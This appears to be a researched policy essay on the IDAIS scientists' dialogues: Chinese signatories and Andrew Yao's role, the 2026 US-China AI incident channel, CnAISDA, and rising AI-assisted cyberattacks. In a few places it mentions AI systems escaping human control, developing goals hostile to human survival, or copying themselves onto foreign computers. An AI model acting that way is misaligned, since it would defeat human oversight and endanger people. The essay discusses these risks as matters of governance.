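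Three weeks later the NCSC said it had in fact seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining software built for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Martin wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

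This supports part of the London forecast. AI was helping people with few resources attack more targets, and some damage had followed. It does not show that they had gained the capabilities of a state, which would mean doing things that ordinary criminals could not do before. However, the scale of attacks can matter to victims as much as their novelty, because an old flaw that a hospital has not repaired still leaves it open to attack.

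The best models were more capable than the tools the NCSC had described in November. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests, although the institute had planted no flaw in it for them to find. Whether the London forecast comes true by spring depends largely on how soon criminals can get models this good. The signatories hoped to delay that with access controls.

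In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also expected AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. This is compatible with the London forecast, since the signatories predicted when attackers would gain a capability, not when someone would use it for a particular kind of attack.

### The US-China agreement of September 2026

Five months after the London dialogue, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House announced this on 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. But in the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Americans refer to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the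 Chinese to an "AI Dialogue".

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that a week later the next round had not yet taken place, and neither government had made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

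Several of these subjects also appear in the IDAIS statements. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting and joint contingency plans, and the London signatories for testing before deployment. In May 2026, Bessent said the two countries wanted the planned talks to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The London signatories had expressed a similar concern a month earlier.

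But there is no public evidence that the dialogues led to the agreement. The two governments did not mention IDAIS in the passages announcing it, and they had their own reasons to worry about criminals with powerful models. The American government has also rejected a central part of the scientists' proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The signatories in Venice and Shanghai had asked for an international body to coordinate safety standards, and the Venice text called for global governance of AI's risks.

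## Yao's part in bringing Chinese scientists into the dialogues

### How many Chinese signatories there were

Four people from mainland China signed the Ditchley statement, and thirteen signed in Beijing five months later. These counts are based on the lists on the IDAIS website and include people of any nationality whose listed post is at an institution in mainland China. They leave out Chinese scientists who work elsewhere, such as Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. The website gives no post for Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and no location for Concordia AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, signed in Shanghai. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, places Fu at Tsinghua and Concordia AI in Beijing, so Fu and Tse both qualify.

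| Dialogue | All signatories | From mainland China | Share | Yao's colleagues at institutes he heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 21% | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 54% | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 12 | 38% | 1 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 47% | 2 |
| London, 2026 | unknown | at least 2 | unknown | unknown |

The Venice figures include Ya-Qin Zhang. The IDAIS website leaves him out, which would give 11 of 31, but FAR.AI's IDAIS page lists him as a signatory. He was a convener of that dialogue, so the omission is probably a mistake. FAR.AI also adds Conor McGurk at Ditchley, which would raise the total there to 20. For London, the articles by Tsinghua University and Tsinghua AIR name only the four conveners as signatories, two of whom work in China.

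Chinese participation jumped in Beijing, fell in Venice and rose again in Shanghai, so location mattered. People can more easily attend a meeting in their own city, and a local partner can bring its own staff. Excluding signatories from the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, 15 of the remaining 28 signatories in Shanghai were Chinese.

The Chinese signatories also changed considerably. Over the first four dialogues, 25 people from mainland China signed at least one statement, but only five of the thirteen who signed in Beijing signed again in Shanghai. Only Yao and, if the FAR.AI page is right, Ya-Qin Zhang signed all four.

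### The kinds of people who joined

Nine of the 25 worked at research institutes with links to the state. Three came from the Beijing Academy of AI, three from Shanghai AI Laboratory, two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and one, Yi Zeng, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Eight more were university academics. According to a New York Times report on the Venice dialogue, reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*, some of the institutes advise the government.

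Six worked in business. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, along with ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, and the investor Edward Tian. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun, another developer, signed in Shanghai. The sixth, Tian Tian, runs RealAI, which sells technology for securing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in people taking the risks seriously.

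No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the four statements. The dialogues may still have had an indirect connection to these companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. Both CAICT signatories chair groups in the alliance. According to Singer and colleagues, seventeen companies, including those three, have signed its voluntary safety commitments.

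Fu Ying is the only former senior official among the 25. She signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and she has contacts in the foreign ministry that no computer scientist could offer. Some people attended without signing. The organisers named Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant in Shanghai. He is not on the list of signatories, but two of his researchers are.

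### The evidence that Yao recruited them

Yao's clearest link to other Chinese signatories is through two colleagues, He Tianxing, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Xu Wei, who signed in Shanghai. Both work at IIIS and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Yao is dean of both institutes. He probably had something to do with their attendance. But they are only two of the 24 other people from mainland China who signed, and neither signed in Beijing, where the largest group of newcomers joined.

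Yao's title of convener is weaker evidence, because three other people share it. Ya-Qin Zhang had at least as good a connection as Yao to one of the Chinese guests at Ditchley, HongJiang Zhang, who was a visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR.

Yao also has unusual standing as a teacher. Singer and colleagues say his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, the Yao Class, has supplied people to some of China's leading AI start-ups and laboratories. Founders who had been his students would probably take an invitation from him seriously. The IDAIS lists give people's posts but not their education, so they do not show whether any of the business signatories studied under him.

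The Safe AI Forum visited Yao's college in March 2026, a month before the London dialogue. The timing suggests that the visit may have concerned invitations, but Tsinghua's account of it does not mention any.

Chinese scientists also joined the dialogues through several other routes. The Beijing Academy of AI was the local partner in Beijing, and its founding chairman, its chairman and its director all signed there. The chairman, Huang Tiejun, had become interested in the subject independently of Yao. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his writing on machines that might surpass the human brain back to 2015. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

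Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, had chaired the science ministry's advisory committee on AI, which published ethical norms in 2021. Yi Zeng also worked on the committee, and in May 2023, five months before Ditchley, he signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Concordia AI was already holding discussions of AI safety in China. Fynn Heide was the press contact for the first dialogue, according to CHAI's press release. He already knew the Chinese field and could have approached many of the guests himself.

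There seems to be no published first-hand account, from Yao or anyone else, of who invited whom. The evidence suggests that Yao brought some of his own colleagues and that his reputation made the meetings more respectable to other Chinese scientists, but it does not show that he recruited most of the Chinese scientists who took part.

### What Yao says in China about AI risk

*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview Yao gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the dialogue there ended. Yao, who had spent his career on proofs, said that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, lacks theoretical guarantees. The designer of a sorting algorithm can prove that it will put any list in order and work out the most steps it could need. Large neural networks have no such guarantees, so the quantitative safety cases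 proposed in Venice would be very hard to write.

He also told Jin that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, was arriving faster than expected. He said "several experts" worried that such systems could escape human control, but he did not present the worry as his own. He said people everywhere could live better if the world governed AI safety well. He thought Shanghai, where his institute is based, could become one of the most important centres for this work by attracting experts from abroad.

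He had been much blunter at the same conference a year earlier, in July 2024, when he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." That is stronger than the English wording of any IDAIS statement.

Logogram thinks it unlikely that Chinese scientists make remarks like these mainly to reassure foreigners. Most of the statements it examined, by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and the Tsinghua professor Zhang Bo, were in Chinese for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Scientists seldom contradict the Communist Party's guidelines, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Logogram also suspects that some scientists comment on AI safety partly to seem farsighted, especially those who came to the subject late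 and have little to say. Yao made both of his remarks at an international conference, so the argument about audiences is weaker in his case. But he has kept to the subject since 2023, which counts against the idea that he was only following a fashion.

### Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan in CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives some of the same people a more official platform. Singer and two colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese documents to find out how it was formed. One of the three, Guest, had written the 2023 report on AI safety dialogues together with Heide, so the study is not wholly independent of the people behind IDAIS.

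They trace the association mainly to the Bletchley summit. When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, some Chinese experts saw a chance to set up a counterpart that could talk to them. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety among their goals for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, but nothing official emerged for months.

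The organisers built CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than choosing among them. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted its launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Singer and colleagues credit Yao, Xue and Fu with different strengths. Yao has scientific prestige, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu knows diplomacy. Fu is not on the association's website, but she became its public champion, writing in the South China Morning Post that it had government support. She and Bengio had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements, but in the same article she disagreed with him about open-source models, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find.

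IDAIS has only a small part in this history. The study describes Yao as one of the main conveners of IDAIS and treats the Ditchley statement as one of several signs that Chinese experts were becoming more concerned. It gives more weight to Bletchley and the May 2023 statement on extinction.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models, as the British and American institutes do. Its main job was to represent China abroad. They thought the government supported it largely to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remained the leadership's priority.

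### Whether the statements influenced Chinese policy

Ya-Qin Zhang made the boldest claim about the dialogues' influence in the organisers' announcement from Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He said that the statements had become "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy. Zhang was a convener speaking in the organisers' own publicity, and he did not name any policy. He may know of private uses, but outsiders cannot check the claim as it stands.

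Some of the measures that look most like results of the dialogues came before them or have a better explanation. The ethical norms of 2021 required that AI stay under human control, but they came two years before the Ditchley meeting. The companies' voluntary commitments followed a similar set that developers had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The party's goal of supervising AI safety came four months after the scientists briefed officials in Beijing, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, not loss of control.

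The closest match is a document that CnAISDA presented at its launch, which calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao, Xue and Fu had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, which had already proposed both. The document also refers to agreements among scientists, without naming any. The overlap is good evidence that participants took ideas from the dialogues into a body with government support, but not that the government adopted them.

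Ideas also travelled from China to the West through the dialogues. The Ditchley statement called AI safety a "global public good". Xue then led the drafting of a report on that theme by several Chinese institutions. It came out in July 2024, two months before the Venice statement, which centred on the same idea.

### Mixed signals from Beijing in autumn 2026

Sceptics can fairly object that none of these people speaks for the Chinese government. In September 2026, American executives were warning that AI might destroy humanity, and China dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering". The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that did not mention extinction. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, reports that Chen's main concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could undermine, followed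 by cyber threats.

Two months later, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, took a very different position, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no equally authoritative outlet had used stronger language on existential risk. But the article did not call for slower development, and some may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. A few days later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of their meeting added little detail.

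The signatories have never claimed to represent Beijing, and a track II dialogue would lose its purpose if they did. In China, academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the leadership, as Singer and colleagues explain, so Yao and Xue can be useful without having authority. Still, foreigners should infer from Yao's signature only that a prominent Chinese scientist can say such things in public, not that the government agrees or would accept the inspections that the Venice and Shanghai statements would require.

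### American objections to cooperation

Other critics think Americans are unwise to cooperate with China on AI safety at all. They had a prominent event to object to at the end of April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill. Three of his four panellists, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Max Tegmark, had signed IDAIS statements. Yao did not take part, but Sanders cited his warning of "existential risks" and asked whether Yao was exaggerating, which Zeng thought he was not.

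Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript and describes the reaction. Fox News reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, though both guests were academics. A Washington Post editorial called his approach a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

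Trump gave a simpler reason in September, a day after the White House announced its own AI dialogue with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On this view, the leading country has more to lose from sharing. Singer and colleagues describe a related worry among American policymakers that technical cooperation could improve Chinese systems with military uses. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. Nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai, though this may be unrelated to the list.

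Xue replied at the Sanders event that both countries gain from safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He suggested that they work together on safety standards and technical protocols, while accepting that they would remain rivals elsewhere. His argument is persuasive for dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that copies itself onto foreign computers, but less so for safety research that also makes models more capable.

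The critics' best argument is about reciprocity. Xue said that China tries to avoid heavy punishment except where there is a clear danger to the public, and he listed companies' voluntary commitments among the ways it manages AI risk. If the United States accepted strict limits while China relied on promises, American developers could fall behind and no one would be safer. That is a strong reason to insist on verification before any binding agreement, but a much weaker reason to avoid meetings like IDAIS, where the participants publish what they agree on and no government gives anything up. Bessent himself was soon planning official talks with Beijing, and in November he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.
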